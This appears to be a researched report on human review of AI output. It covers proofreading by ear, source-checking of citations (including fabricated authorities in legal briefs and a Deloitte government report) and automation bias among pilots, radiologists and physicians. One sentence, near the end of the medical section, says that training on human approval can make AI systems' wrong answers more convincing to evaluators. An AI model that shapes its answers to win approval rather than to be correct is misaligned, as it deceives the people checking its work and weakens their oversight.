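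The results may not apply to skilled readers either. The project also tested reading comprehension. California State University, Northridge's *Effects of Assistive Technology on Postsecondary Students with Learning Disabilities* reports that the weakest readers understood more with the speech software, but the more proficient readers understood less. People who review documents for a living are more likely to resemble the proficient readers.

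In *The Myth of Revising by Ear*, Kim (2025) had multilingual students at a large research university write and revise two texts in a second language, one while reading aloud and the other while reading silently. The results suggest that reading aloud may help students with better English more than those with weaker English, who had difficulty dividing their attention.

These findings are compatible, because Kim's students had to read aloud themselves. Weak readers may benefit when software pronounces the words for them and do worse when they have to pronounce the words while checking. If so, reviewers working in a second language would do better to start with text-to-speech than with reading aloud. This inference draws on two quite different groups of students, though, and needs a direct test.

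### Tests on translation

Translation researchers have run the tests closest to reviewing AI output, because their participants corrected text written by another person or a machine and had the original beside it. In the earliest test, published in 2019, eleven revisers checked a human translation of a French text into English. One group worked in silence, while the other could have a synthetic voice read each French sentence aloud. The group with the voice corrected 60% of the errors, and the silent group corrected 48%.

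The voice read the French original to these revisers, much as a copyholder once read the original aloud to a proofreader. They corrected 66% of accuracy errors, against 37% in the silent group, but the two groups corrected almost the same share of fluency errors (52% and 51%). Hearing the French therefore seems to have helped them notice where the English departed from it, more than where the English was clumsy. Several said that the voice made them concentrate more on the source.

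The result is only a promising lead because so few people took part. In a group of six, a single reviser who corrected 90% of the errors instead of 30% would raise the average by ten points, which is most of the gap between the groups. Seven of the eleven revisers preferred working with the voice, but some revisers found it hard to read two texts and listen at once, or lost concentration during long sentences.

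In *Error Annotation in Post-Editing Machine Translation*, Brockmann, Wiesinger and Ciobanu (2022) asked 17 students to mark and correct the errors in Google's German translation of a stage play. The students had 45 minutes for each of four parts. They did the first part in silence, and for the fourth they had software read both the English and the German aloud. They missed 52% of the errors in silence and 46% with speech, but the share of their markings where the researchers saw no error rose from 21% to 34%.

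With speech, the students caught more errors and raised more false alarms. This does not necessarily mean that speech made them more inclined to mark something as wrong, because the two parts also contained different numbers of errors. The first had 91 and the fourth had 45, yet the students made almost the same number of markings in each, 492 and 487. When a text contains fewer errors, a larger share of a reader's markings will be mistaken even if the reader is no more inclined to mark things.

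The students did not always reach the end of a part in the time allowed. Judging by the published averages for errors marked correctly and the share missed, they got through about half of the first part and more than three-quarters of the fourth. That gives about 2.6 wrong markings per hundred words in silence and 2.8 with speech, which is hardly any difference. This estimate assumes that the errors were spread evenly through each part, but it suggests that most of the apparent rise in false alarms came from the text rather than the voice.

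The same caution applies to the fall in misses, because the experiment can't separate any effect of speech from the effects of practice and the change of text. Every student worked in silence first and with both voices last, after practising on three parts of the play, and the fourth part may have contained easier errors. Twelve of the 17 students missed fewer errors with speech. One of the other five had technical trouble with the software and missed 31 percentage points more. Without that student, the average improvement would have been about eight points instead of six.

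Rios, Brockmann and colleagues (2024) dealt with several of these problems in *Bayesian Hierarchical Modelling for Analysing the Effect of Speech Synthesis*. They recruited 21 professional translators to correct English-to-German machine translations of public-health factsheets. Each translator worked both in silence and with speech available for either language, and the researchers swapped two of the four texts between conditions for every other translator. They scored the finished translations out of 100, deducting points for machine errors the translators had left in and new errors they had introduced, and deducting more for serious errors.

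Speech raised the score by an estimated 0.36 points, but the 95% interval ran from a loss of 2.12 points to a gain of 2.82, so the true effect could be a modest benefit, a modest harm or nothing. Speech much more clearly slowed the translators down. They corrected about 137 fewer words an hour (interval 66 to 201 fewer), a drop of roughly 14% from their average of about 980 in silence. On a 10,000-word job, that would add more than an hour and a half of work for no gain that the researchers could detect.

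Only one of the translators had used speech for this kind of work before, so Rios and colleagues reasonably expect the loss of speed to shrink with practice. Practice might also improve quality, but the experiment gives no evidence of that.

Ciobanu, Rios and colleagues give a fuller account of the same experiment in *L'impacte de l'ús de text a veu (TTS)* (2024). They report that 14 of the 21 translators preferred to work with speech and nine said it helped them detect errors, though the translators' scores showed no such benefit. Cushing and Bodner's participants, by contrast, benefited without noticing. Reviewers' opinions of the aid are therefore a poor guide to whether it works.

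The professionals may have gained less than Cushing and Bodner's readers because translators who compare each sentence with its original already read slowly and with a specific question in mind. The two experiments also involved different errors. A wrong verb can sound wrong to anyone who knows the language, but a mistranslated sentence is often still good German.

### Which errors a listener can hear

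The table sorts errors by how they would sound when software reads the draft aloud. This sorting is based on reasoning about speech, not measured detection rates.

| Error | Example | What the listener hears |
|---|---|---|
| Missing small word | "She jumped off swing" | A gap in the sentence |
| Repeated word | "off the the swing" | A stutter |
| Wrong verb form | "The officers has left" | A clash, to a fluent speaker |
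| Homophone | "the school principle" | The correct word |
| Missing capital or apostrophe | "in london" | Nothing unusual |
| Missing *not* | "The offer is open to contractors" | A normal sentence |
| Wrong figure | "thirteen days' notice" for thirty | A normal sentence |
| Invented source | A plausible author, title and year | A normal reference |

The UNC Writing Center also notes that omitted words and copy-and-paste errors are hard to see on the page but very likely to sound wrong. However, a listener can hear an omission only if it breaks the sentence, so a missing *the* is noticeable, but a missing *not* can go unnoticed because it leaves a complete sentence with the opposite meaning.

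Listening is particularly weak for checking figures, because *thirteen* and *thirty* sound much alike. A listener who expects "thirty days" may hear it when the text says "thirteen", just as a silent reader may misread it. Text-to-speech software can also hide an error by expanding an abbreviation. If it reads *Dr* as "Doctor" when the writer meant "Drive", the listener doesn't hear the text as written.

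Most of the dangerous errors in an AI draft fall in the lower part of the table, so having the draft read aloud mainly checks for faults it is unlikely to have. This check is more useful for passages that a person has edited or pasted together, which often contain a stray word or half a sentence.

Listening to the source is more promising, because the reviewer may hear something that contradicts a plausible but false statement in the draft. For example, a police officer could play the body-camera recording while reading the AI draft. If the draft says that the suspect threatened someone but the recording contains no threat, the officer has a reason to question it. The best support for this method is the 2019 translation experiment, which involved only eleven people.

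### How to use speech in a review

The evidence is too limited to justify requiring reading aloud for every document. Reviewers who want to use it can avoid most of the problems found in the experiments with the following procedure.

1. **Check the facts separately.** Compare figures, names, quotations and references with their sources by eye. Listening is an extra pass for wording, and if there is time for only one of the two, the source check should come first.

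2. **Choose the voice to suit the job.** Use software when the reviewer knows the text well or is working in a second language, because software won't fill in missing words. Reading aloud oneself has the better experimental support for grammar and word choice. When the source is a recording or another text, play or read out the source and keep the draft on the screen.

3. **Keep the text in view.** Turn on word highlighting if the program has it, and enlarge the text. Don't listen while doing something else.

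4. **Work in short stretches.** Stop the voice after each sentence or short paragraph. Revisers in the 2019 experiment had trouble when they tried to edit one sentence while still listening to another, so pause before making a correction. Someone reading aloud should rest when tired, since the handbook page *Why?* warns that the technique can fail with tired writers.

5. **Confirm each objection before changing anything.** A sentence can sound odd and still be right, especially in a contract or a technical manual. Look again at the wording and, where the meaning is in doubt, at the source. Otherwise the reviewer may replace a correct but awkward phrase with a smooth and wrong one.

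6. **Allow for the lost time.** First-time users should expect to work perhaps 14% more slowly. If the deadline doesn't move, they may rush the last pages and lose whatever they gained on the first ones.

7. **Measure the benefit.** Give each reviewer comparable texts with known errors, some to check with speech and some in silence, and vary which comes first. Count the misses, the false alarms and the minutes. Keep using speech with the reviewers whose results improve, whether or not they enjoy it.

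## Checking facts, quotations and citations in machine-written text

An invented court case is much harder to notice than a doubled *the*, which a reader can catch without knowing anything about the subject. In April 2025 Michael Wilner, a retired federal magistrate judge in California, read a ten-page legal brief and found its authorities persuasive, or at least intriguing. He had no reason to doubt them until he looked some of them up in a legal database to learn more and discovered that they didn't exist, as he recounts in his sanctions order in *Lacey v. State Farm* (C.D. Cal., 2025).

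### Why a false sentence looks like a true one

Reviewers often judge facts by the writing around them. When a colleague writes a report in a hurry, the paragraph with the wrong figure may also contain a clumsy sentence or an incomplete reference, and an experienced editor learns to slow down there. This works because people who are careless about wording are often careless about facts too. But a language model writes true and false sentences with the same polish, and its invented references include an author, year, volume and page numbers.

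If false claims sound odd to the reviewer no more often than true ones, questioning the odd-sounding claims removes errors no faster than questioning claims at random. Reading more carefully doesn't help, because the text doesn't contain the information needed to tell which claims are false. The reviewer has to get it from memory or by checking a source.

Reviewers can catch some errors without the source because the text contradicts itself. If the shares in a table add up to 130%, something is wrong, though the reviewer still needs the source to find out which figure to change. Reviewers can also miss errors that contradict what they already know. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two", even though they know the story is about Noah.

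Polished text may also get less editing. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, Hazra, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial in which people with relevant expertise had incentives to edit scientific abstracts well for a hypothetical conference. Some edited abstracts written by AI, and others edited abstracts written by people. When participants weren't told the source, they made fewer changes to the AI abstracts, often because they found them more readable. When they were told, they edited both kinds about equally, mainly because they changed the human abstracts less. The trial counted edits rather than errors found, and a well-written abstract may need fewer edits, so it doesn't prove that people missed more errors in the AI text.

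Requiring people to approve a draft doesn't guarantee that they check it. In *Usable Is Not Enough*, Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026) had 63 people, mostly students and researchers, spend about 15 minutes with an AI system for writing literature reviews. The system stopped at three points until the user approved its work. Afterwards, 35% rated their trust in its summaries without additional human checking at four or five out of five. People who expected the tool to save them more time tended to trust it more, though the correlation was modest (0.30). Someone who trusts an unchecked summary has little reason to open the cited papers. But these are attitudes after a short trial, so they can't show how many people opened the papers or how many false statements they missed.

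### Revising with and without the original

Translation researchers can test the value of a source check directly by having revisers work without the original text. In results published in 2005, Brunette, Gagnon and Hine found that revisers who compared the translation with the original did better on both accuracy and readability than those who saw only the translation. The researchers had been looking for a faster way to revise, and had expected that an experienced reviser who knew the subject could manage with the translation alone. They called revision without the original "an irrational practice, even less helpful than no revision", in a passage that Isabelle Robert (2014) quotes in *La relecture unilingue*.

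A review can make a text worse if the reviser changes things that were right. If a translation has ten errors, and a reviser corrects three but introduces four, the client gets a translation with eleven. A reviewer of an AI draft can do the same harm by replacing a surprising but correct figure with a more plausible one.

Robert's own experiment gives milder support. Sixteen professional revisers each revised four comparable texts, using a different procedure for each:

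- reading the translation alone, and consulting the original only when in doubt
- comparing the whole translation with the original
- making the full comparison, then reading the translation alone
- reading the translation alone, then making the full comparison

Reviewers did not find significantly fewer errors when they read the translation alone than when they compared it once with the source, and they weren't significantly faster. They did significantly worse than with the two double procedures, but took less time. Robert and Van Waes, who also tested the four procedures with 16 professionals, found no significant difference between one full comparison and either double procedure. They concluded that a second reading didn't seem worth the effort.

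These results are consistent if "no significant difference" is taken to mean only that 16 people were too few to reveal one. In that case, they don't show that reading alone is as good as comparing, or that comparing is as good as doing both. The most likely order is that reading alone is worst, a single comparison is better and a double procedure is perhaps slightly better still. That supports comparing with the source, but less strongly than the 2005 verdict does.

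Robert's revisers also had the advantage of being able to consult the original when a passage made them suspicious. Robert quotes Mossop, who wrote a standard manual on revision, as finding that this way of working "can be very effective" and that workshop participants are often surprised by how many errors it reveals. It probably works best when a misunderstanding produces an awkward sentence, so someone reviewing a fluent AI draft may never become suspicious enough to check the source.

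The order of reading may also matter. *Translation Revision* reports that the revisers who found the most errors all started from the translation, while those who started from the original found the fewest. Better revisers may just prefer that order. Still, it makes sense to read a claim before opening its source, because the reviewer then knows what to look for.

### A brief that nobody checked

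The brief that misled Wilner came from two law firms, Ellis George and K&L Gates, which were representing the plaintiff in a dispute with the insurer State Farm. A lawyer at Ellis George used AI tools to generate an outline and sent it to K&L Gates without saying where it came from. The lawyers there didn't ask, and they put the material into the brief. Apparently nobody at either firm checked the citations before filing.

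About nine of the 27 citations were wrong in some way. At least two of the cited cases didn't exist, and several quotations attributed to real cases were fabricated. One of these was a long passage, very helpful to the plaintiff, supposedly from the 1985 California decision *National Steel Products*. That decision is real, so a reviewer who only checked that it existed would have missed the fabricated quotation.

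Wilner emailed the lawyers about two authorities that he couldn't verify. Later that day K&L Gates sent a new version without those two, and an associate thanked him for catching them. The new version still contained about six other AI errors. The lawyers had treated the two invented authorities as isolated slips, but they were a strong reason to doubt the rest of the research. A tired lawyer can easily copy the wrong page number, but is unlikely to produce a non-existent case through the same kind of mistake. Checking all 27 citations at three minutes each would have taken 81 minutes. Wilner struck the briefs, refused the plaintiff's requests on the disputed issue and ordered the firms to pay $31,100.

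A review stage doesn't keep out invented material if reviewers don't properly compare the text with its sources. In April 2026 the New York law firm Sullivan & Cromwell apologised to a bankruptcy judge for a motion that contained material invented by AI. The firm had trained its lawyers to "trust nothing and verify everything". According to Above the Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Files Emergency 'Please Don't Sanction Us For All These AI Hallucinations' Letter* (2026), the firm admitted that staff hadn't followed its AI policy and that its ordinary citation review had missed the AI errors as well as human ones. There were about 40 corrections across several documents, some of them to quotations that weren't in the cases cited. Lawyers from an opposing firm had found the errors, according to The Star's *AI 'hallucinations' created errors in court filing, top law firm says* (2026).

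Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of legal cases in which filings contained AI hallucinations. It held 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to Amanda Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). Most involve people representing themselves, as Hicks notes in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (2026). A separate British count had reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases by October, according to Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026).

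Neither count gives the rate at which review fails. With a few exceptions, Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* includes only decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. It therefore omits fakes that reviewers remove before filing and fakes that both the reviewers and the judge miss. Nobody knows how many of lawyers' and litigants' drafts contained invented material to begin with. If 10,000 did, the 2,334 known failures would mean that at least 23% got through, but if 100,000 did, the minimum would be about 2%.

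The number of new cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin credits better AI models and tools, and doesn't regard hallucinations as a major problem. He may well be right, but better models make fewer errors, so the count would fall even if people checked as badly as before. It would also fall if the errors became harder for courts to notice. Anyone with a legal database can identify an invented case in seconds, but they have to read a real case to discover that it doesn't support the argument.

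Facts, quotations and citations still need checking when the AI tool searches real documents. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal research tools of this kind. Newer versions may hallucinate less.

### Deloitte's report to the Australian government

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the computer system behind its Targeted Compliance Framework, the rules for penalising welfare recipients who don't meet job-search obligations. The contract was originally worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive.

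The department had agreed that Deloitte could use a language model to analyse the system's code. The known errors came from two smaller jobs at the end. Deloitte explained in a letter, which the Department of Finance later released, that its team had used AI to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format citations. Completing a citation means supplying facts, and a language model that lacks them can make them up.

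Deloitte had trained its team to review AI output against source materials. The team reviewed the output and corrected some errors, but missed others. Staff at the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations also looked at the footnotes. Emails released by the department show that on 1 July 2025 they sent Deloitte a list of "formatting issues", mostly broken links. Somebody had evidently clicked on the links, but the invented books and articles had none, at least in the final report.

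Deloitte delivered the final report on 4 July. Seven weeks later, a journalist at the *Australian Financial Review* contacted the department on behalf of a worried welfare academic. The report attributed two books to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed that neither existed. Five days later, the journalist asked about a court case that Deloitte had used AI to summarise. The report quoted "Justice Davis" from paragraphs 25 and 26 of a court order. The judge's name is Davies, the order has no such paragraphs, and the quoted words don't appear in it.

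Deloitte repaid the final instalment, A$97,587.11, after the department demanded it. In letters the department also released, Deloitte maintained that the corrections changed none of its findings or recommendations. Fortune (2025) reported that the revised version disclosed the use of AI and dropped the fabricated quotations. Deloitte may be right about its findings, since its team had also examined code and interviewed people, but any reference that could be removed without affecting the argument was not supporting it.

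After the complaints, the department checked the references one by one. Its log marks each as "Accurate" or "Review required", with a note and usually a link to the real document. The log and the journalist's questions reveal several different kinds of failure:

| What the report cited | Does the source exist? | Does it support the report? |
|---|---|---|
| A 2021 book by Crawford about the welfare agency Centrelink | No | There is nothing to check |
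| Paragraphs 25 and 26 of a court order | The order does, the paragraphs don't | No |
| A 2024 article by the welfare scholar Terry Carney | Yes, under another title | Apparently not, from the journalist's description |
| A 2017 ombudsman's report, "No 3" | Yes, but it is No 2 | The log doesn't record this |

The log is a good model, but it shows that a source check can miss errors. The wrong number for the ombudsman's report appears in three footnotes, but the checkers flagged it in only two and marked the third "Accurate". They also accepted citations that placed another article by Carney in two different journals. The log has no column for the sentence each reference was meant to support, so the check mainly tests whether the references are real and correctly described. That would not catch the problem with Carney's article, which is real but seems to be about something else. According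 to the journalist, Deloitte used it to justify defining "core architectural principles", whereas the article argues against excessive conditionality.

### Checking claim by claim

Reviewers can avoid this gap by building the log from the claims instead of the references. The log will then also include statements that have no reference.

1. List every statement that a source could prove wrong, including figures, dates, quotations and accounts of what a law or experiment established. Split sentences that make several claims. "In 2019 the judge ruled that the debt was unlawful" needs at least two checks, one for the date and one for the ruling.

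2. Rank the claims by the harm that would follow if they were false and someone acted on them. Don't rank them by how doubtful they look. A missing *not* in a contract summary belongs near the top however natural the sentence sounds.

3. Open each source in a library catalogue, court database or other record that doesn't depend on the AI system. When a court challenged the lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, they produced copies of the decisions they had cited. ChatGPT had generated the copies too. Software can help to find sources and compare them with the text, but somebody still has to see the original.

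4. Confirm that the source exists and that it supports the claim. Search for the exact words of a quotation, then read enough around them to see whether the author meant what the draft implies. For a paraphrase, find the passage that comes closest and compare the two.

5. Record the result, with the page or paragraph, the date and the checker's name. "Could not find" is a result, and the claim should stay out of the document until someone resolves it. Replacing the missing source with a real one on the same subject isn't a correction unless someone has read the new source and found that it supports the claim.

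If any source turns out to be invented, reviewers should check every remaining claim from the same draft, whatever its priority. K&L Gates had the chance to do this but only removed two citations.

### What the check costs

A report with 60 claims takes three hours to check at three minutes a claim, and ten hours at ten minutes a claim. Three minutes is plenty of time to check a figure on a public web page, but not to check a claim against a court decision or a book that the library has to order.

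Suppose the reviewer has one hour, enough to check 20 of the 60 claims. Six of the 60 are false, and two of those six are serious errors that fall among the 20 claims that could do the most harm. Assume, generously, that the reviewer recognises every false claim once they open its source.

| Method | Time | Serious errors found | Minor errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check all 60 claims | 3 hours | 2 of 2 | 4 of 4 |
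| Check the 20 most harmful | 1 hour | 2 of 2 | 0 of 4 |
| Check 20 at random | 1 hour | 0.7 on average | 1.3 on average |

Both one-hour methods find two errors on average, but the random sample has a 44% chance of missing both serious errors, so ranking is clearly better for making this report safer.

A random sample can instead be used to estimate how many errors the whole report contains. If two of the 20 sampled claims are false, the best guess is that about six of all 60 are. The estimate is rough, and a sample with no errors doesn't prove that the report has none. If six of the 60 claims were false, a random sample of 20 would contain none of them about one time in 13. The 20 highest-ranked claims can't be used to estimate errors in the other 40, because an AI system may make more mistakes in footnotes, say, than in headline figures.

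Ranking also depends on the reviewer's judgement of what could do harm. Someone ranking the claims in Deloitte's report might well have put the citations at the bottom, treating them as formatting. A sensible compromise is to spend 45 minutes on the 15 highest-ranked claims and the remaining 15 minutes on five chosen at random from the rest, and to check everything if one of those five is false. In the example, if the first 15 claims include both serious errors, the random five have only a 39% chance of including at least one of the four minor ones, but ranking alone would leave all the lower-ranked claims unchecked.

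For an important document, checking everything is usually cheaper than missing an error. The Deloitte draft that the department looked at in July 2025 had at least 138 footnotes. Checking them at three minutes each would have taken about seven hours. Deloitte later refunded A$97,587.11.

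## Reviewing machine recommendations in medicine and other judgement tasks

Someone reviewing a diagnosis or a recommended course of action has to judge the same evidence the machine used, usually with the machine's answer already on the screen. A radiologist can't look up whether a faint shadow on a mammogram is cancer, the way a lawyer can look up a cited case.

Automation bias can lead to two kinds of mistake. A *commission error* is following a wrong recommendation, such as prescribing the wrong drug because the software suggested it. An *omission error* is overlooking a problem because the machine didn't flag it, such as missing a dangerous drug interaction because no alert appeared.

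### Students and pilots in a simulated cockpit

Much of the research on these errors goes back to an experiment that the psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier published in 1999 with Mark Burdick of NASA. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, gives the details. Eighty students flew eight simulated flights of about eight minutes each. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, and pressed a button whenever a gauge went into the red or their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. There were 100 such events.

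Half the students had a computer aid that announced events and told them what to do. The researchers told these students that the aid sometimes made mistakes but that the gauges and map were always right. The aid failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions six other times.

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Those with the aid followed its wrong instructions 65% of the time, although the correct reading was on the same screen. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six.

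This wasn't because they thought the aid was nearly perfect, since they guessed that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%. Those who thought it gave more wrong instructions made fewer errors of both kinds (correlations of −0.35 and −0.44), but perhaps only because people who kept checking the gauges also noticed more of the aid's mistakes.

The aid still helped overall. Students with it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, and students without it to about 84. Judging by the averages, the aid gained them 11 correct responses on the 88 events it handled properly and led them to miss about six on the other 12. But they would have got 88 right by simply following the aid every time, so their own judgement added very little.

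Professional pilots have made the same kind of mistake. Aviation Today (2000) describes simulated flights in which nearly all the pilots shut down an engine because of a false fire warning, although they could have checked five other signs of fire. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

Skitka's team also tested training, with 144 students. Telling them that they must verify every instruction made no reliable difference. Teaching them about the two kinds of error reduced the average number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.8 to 2.6 out of six, but didn't reduce omission errors. That is not so surprising, because a missing alert, unlike an instruction, gives people nothing specific to check.

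### Radiologists reading scans

Dratsch and colleagues (2023) tested commission errors in mammography. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, reports that 27 radiologists in the study read 50 mammograms with what they believed were suggestions from a new AI product. The suggestions were ratings on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The first ten were correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

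| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestions were right. When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced readers did much better than the others, but even they gave the wrong rating more than half the time. A hospital that measured its readers only while the software was working well would see little benefit from experience.

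The size of these drops is weak evidence about ordinary practice. As Sánchez points out, the AI was simulated, it was wrong far more often than systems in clinical use, and no patient's care depended on the answers. The drops also compare radiologists' performance with good and bad advice, so they combine the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones.

A smaller experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, did compare reading with and without AI. Nine readers looked for bulges in the brain's blood vessels, and in some healthy cases the AI marked a bulge that wasn't there. Inexperienced readers called 63% of those cases unremarkable without the AI, but only 23% with it. For moderately experienced readers the share fell from 60% to 47%, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 63%. With so few readers, the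 experiment can't show that experts are unaffected. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, found that experts can become complacent about machines too, and that practice alone doesn't overcome it.

Omission errors also occur in radiology. In an eye-tracking experiment that Sánchez reviews, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers the AI failed to flag, the typical reader found 71% when working alone and 39% when using the AI. The experiment had only ten readers and an unusually large number of AI errors, but the result resembles the students' failure to notice unannounced events.

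Sánchez describes another experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount under both labels, so some of what researchers call automation bias may be a more general tendency to follow advice when unsure.

The best evidence from real screening is much more favourable. The MASAI trial in Sweden randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read either with AI support or by the standard method, in which two radiologists read each one. Sánchez reports that AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with the standard method, and cut the reading workload by 44%. It also did no worse on cancers that came to light between screening rounds. If radiologists missed many cancers because the AI had not flagged them, they found more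 than enough others to compensate. The trial therefore shows that AI can improve screening by radiologists, but because no group was read by AI alone, it can't show whether radiologists improve on the AI's reading.

### Forty-four physicians and an unreliable chatbot

Qazi and colleagues' *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial in 2025, tested whether physicians trained to use language models would still follow wrong advice from one. The 44 participants, from several medical institutions in Pakistan, had all completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult diagnostic recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside their usual resources if they chose.

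The researchers gave half the physicians recommendations with planted errors in three of the six cases, and gave the other half unaltered recommendations. Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group they came from. According to the trial's preregistration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), participants earned points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence they gave for and against each, their final choice and the next steps they proposed.

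Physicians who received faulty advice scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for those who received unaltered advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 8.3 to 19.7. The top diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases with faulty advice and 90.5% with unaltered advice.

These averages include three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the physicians with faulty advice would have got the top diagnosis right in about 62% of the altered cases, a drop of about 29 points. The drop was probably larger among those who read the advice, because, according to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT.

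However, few hospitals would use a system that gave bad advice in half of all cases. If the advice were wrong in one case in 20, and wrong advice misled physicians as often as in the trial, it would reduce the share of correct top diagnoses by about 1.4 points overall. That average is much less alarming, though a patient whose physician received wrong advice would be no better off. The trial can't show whether physicians would be more or less alert if errors were that rare.

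The trial has other limits. The physicians all worked in one country, and they made their diagnoses from written cases. Every participant had taken the 20-hour course, so the trial shows that the training didn't prevent the problem, but not whether it reduced it. There was also no group without AI, so the trial can't show whether physicians did worse with faulty advice than with none. Even so, the interval is far from zero, and the physicians had been taught to be critical of this sort of output. A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a way to make physicians more careful.

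### The effort of correcting a machine

Reviewers may let an error pass because correcting it is more work than accepting it. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested this with 2,784 online workers in the United States. Each worker saw ten tables from company reports. A figure above each table gave the company's greenhouse gas emissions in a particular year, "according to the AI", and the worker had to say whether it was correct. The researchers had written the figures themselves. They scored only the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

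Half the workers only had to mark a figure as wrong, while the others also had to find and enter the right one. As expected, those who had to enter corrections marked fewer figures as wrong and missed more errors. But they also raised fewer false alarms, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%. In a fuller analysis that accounted for differences between the workers, accuracy was about the same in both groups.

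Beck and colleagues describe this as reduced engagement. In signal detection terms, it looks more like a shift in the criterion, with people more reluctant to object, than a loss of sensitivity. Whether that is a problem depends on how serious the consequences of a missed error are. Where it is a problem, Beck and colleagues suggest that one group could judge the figures and another could correct those the first group flags.

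About 1,200 of the workers had answered a survey on their attitudes to AI a week earlier. Those with less favourable views missed fewer errors but raised more false alarms, and were more accurate overall. More than half of the scored figures were wrong, and suspicion improves accuracy when errors are that common, so the result doesn't show that organisations should choose sceptics as reviewers.

Suppose a sceptic catches ten percentage points more of the errors than an enthusiast, but also wrongly flags five points more of the correct items. If four items in seven are wrong, as in the experiment, the sceptic is 3.6 points more accurate. If only one item in 20 is wrong, the sceptic is about 4.3 points less accurate, because there are many more correct items to flag wrongly.

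Workers did equally well whether the AI's first three figures had all been right or all wrong. Offering a £0.75 bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers didn't improve performance, though the bonus may have been too small and gone to too few people.

Detection depended far more on what the workers had to know. They caught 82% of figures with wrong digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but 31% of figures that came from the right place in the table and broke the rules for what to count. They could have checked the instructions at the bottom of every screen, but however hard they worked or suspicious they were, they had to understand the rules to see that anything was wrong.

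Online workers have little stake in the answers, which is one reason for caution about all these results. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. The four that didn't all used specialists doing tasks that fitted their work. Among the studies that did find it, the evidence was much weaker when specialists did realistic tasks. Results from online workers may therefore overstate how readily professionals accept wrong answers, although the physicians in Pakistan did accept some.

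### Rejecting advice that was right

Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake of rejecting correct output. Psychologists call a general distrust of machine decisions *algorithm aversion*. Beck and colleagues cite earlier research in which people lost confidence in an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even though it did better than people overall.

Sometimes the reviewer doesn't know enough to recognise a right answer. One table in the emissions experiment came from a BlackBerry report. The AI's figure was correct, but confirming it required knowing the difference between two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity. Only 21% of the workers accepted the figure. The other 79% rejected it, and if their answers had been final, the review would have put an error into the data.

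Physicians may have failed to use good advice in a 2024 trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. Fifty physicians in the United States had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Some could use GPT-4, while the others had only their usual resources. The typical score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 on its own scored 92%, according to Sánchez, so the physicians would apparently have scored higher by copying its answers.

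The doctors did not necessarily read good answers and reject them. They were given a chatbot to question rather than a finished diagnosis to approve, so some may never have asked it anything useful. Others may have settled on a diagnosis first and dismissed whatever contradicted it. Goh and colleagues proposed explanations of both kinds but tested neither.

Sánchez suggests that AI helped in breast screening but not in this trial because its output was easier to check in screening. Software that marks a spot on a mammogram shows the radiologist where to look, and checking the spot takes only a moment. Checking a chatbot's diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as reaching one from scratch. A physician who can't do that reasoning reliably can't tell good advice from bad, and so will follow some wrong answers and reject some right ones. Nobody has tested this directly, but it fits the emissions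 experiment, in which workers did well when they could check a figure by looking at the table and badly when they had to apply a rule they didn't understand.

Training AI systems on human approval can make their wrong answers more convincing to the people who evaluate them, and so make bad advice harder to recognise.

### When people and machines do better together

Most experiments on AI assistance compare people who have AI with people who don't. That comparison suits a hospital deciding whether to buy the software, but testing whether human review improves the AI's output requires comparing people who have AI with the AI alone.

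*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that had measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, so this is largely evidence about people reviewing recommendations. The paper reports differences in performance as Hedges' *g*, which measures the gap between two groups in standard deviations; 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.5 is medium.

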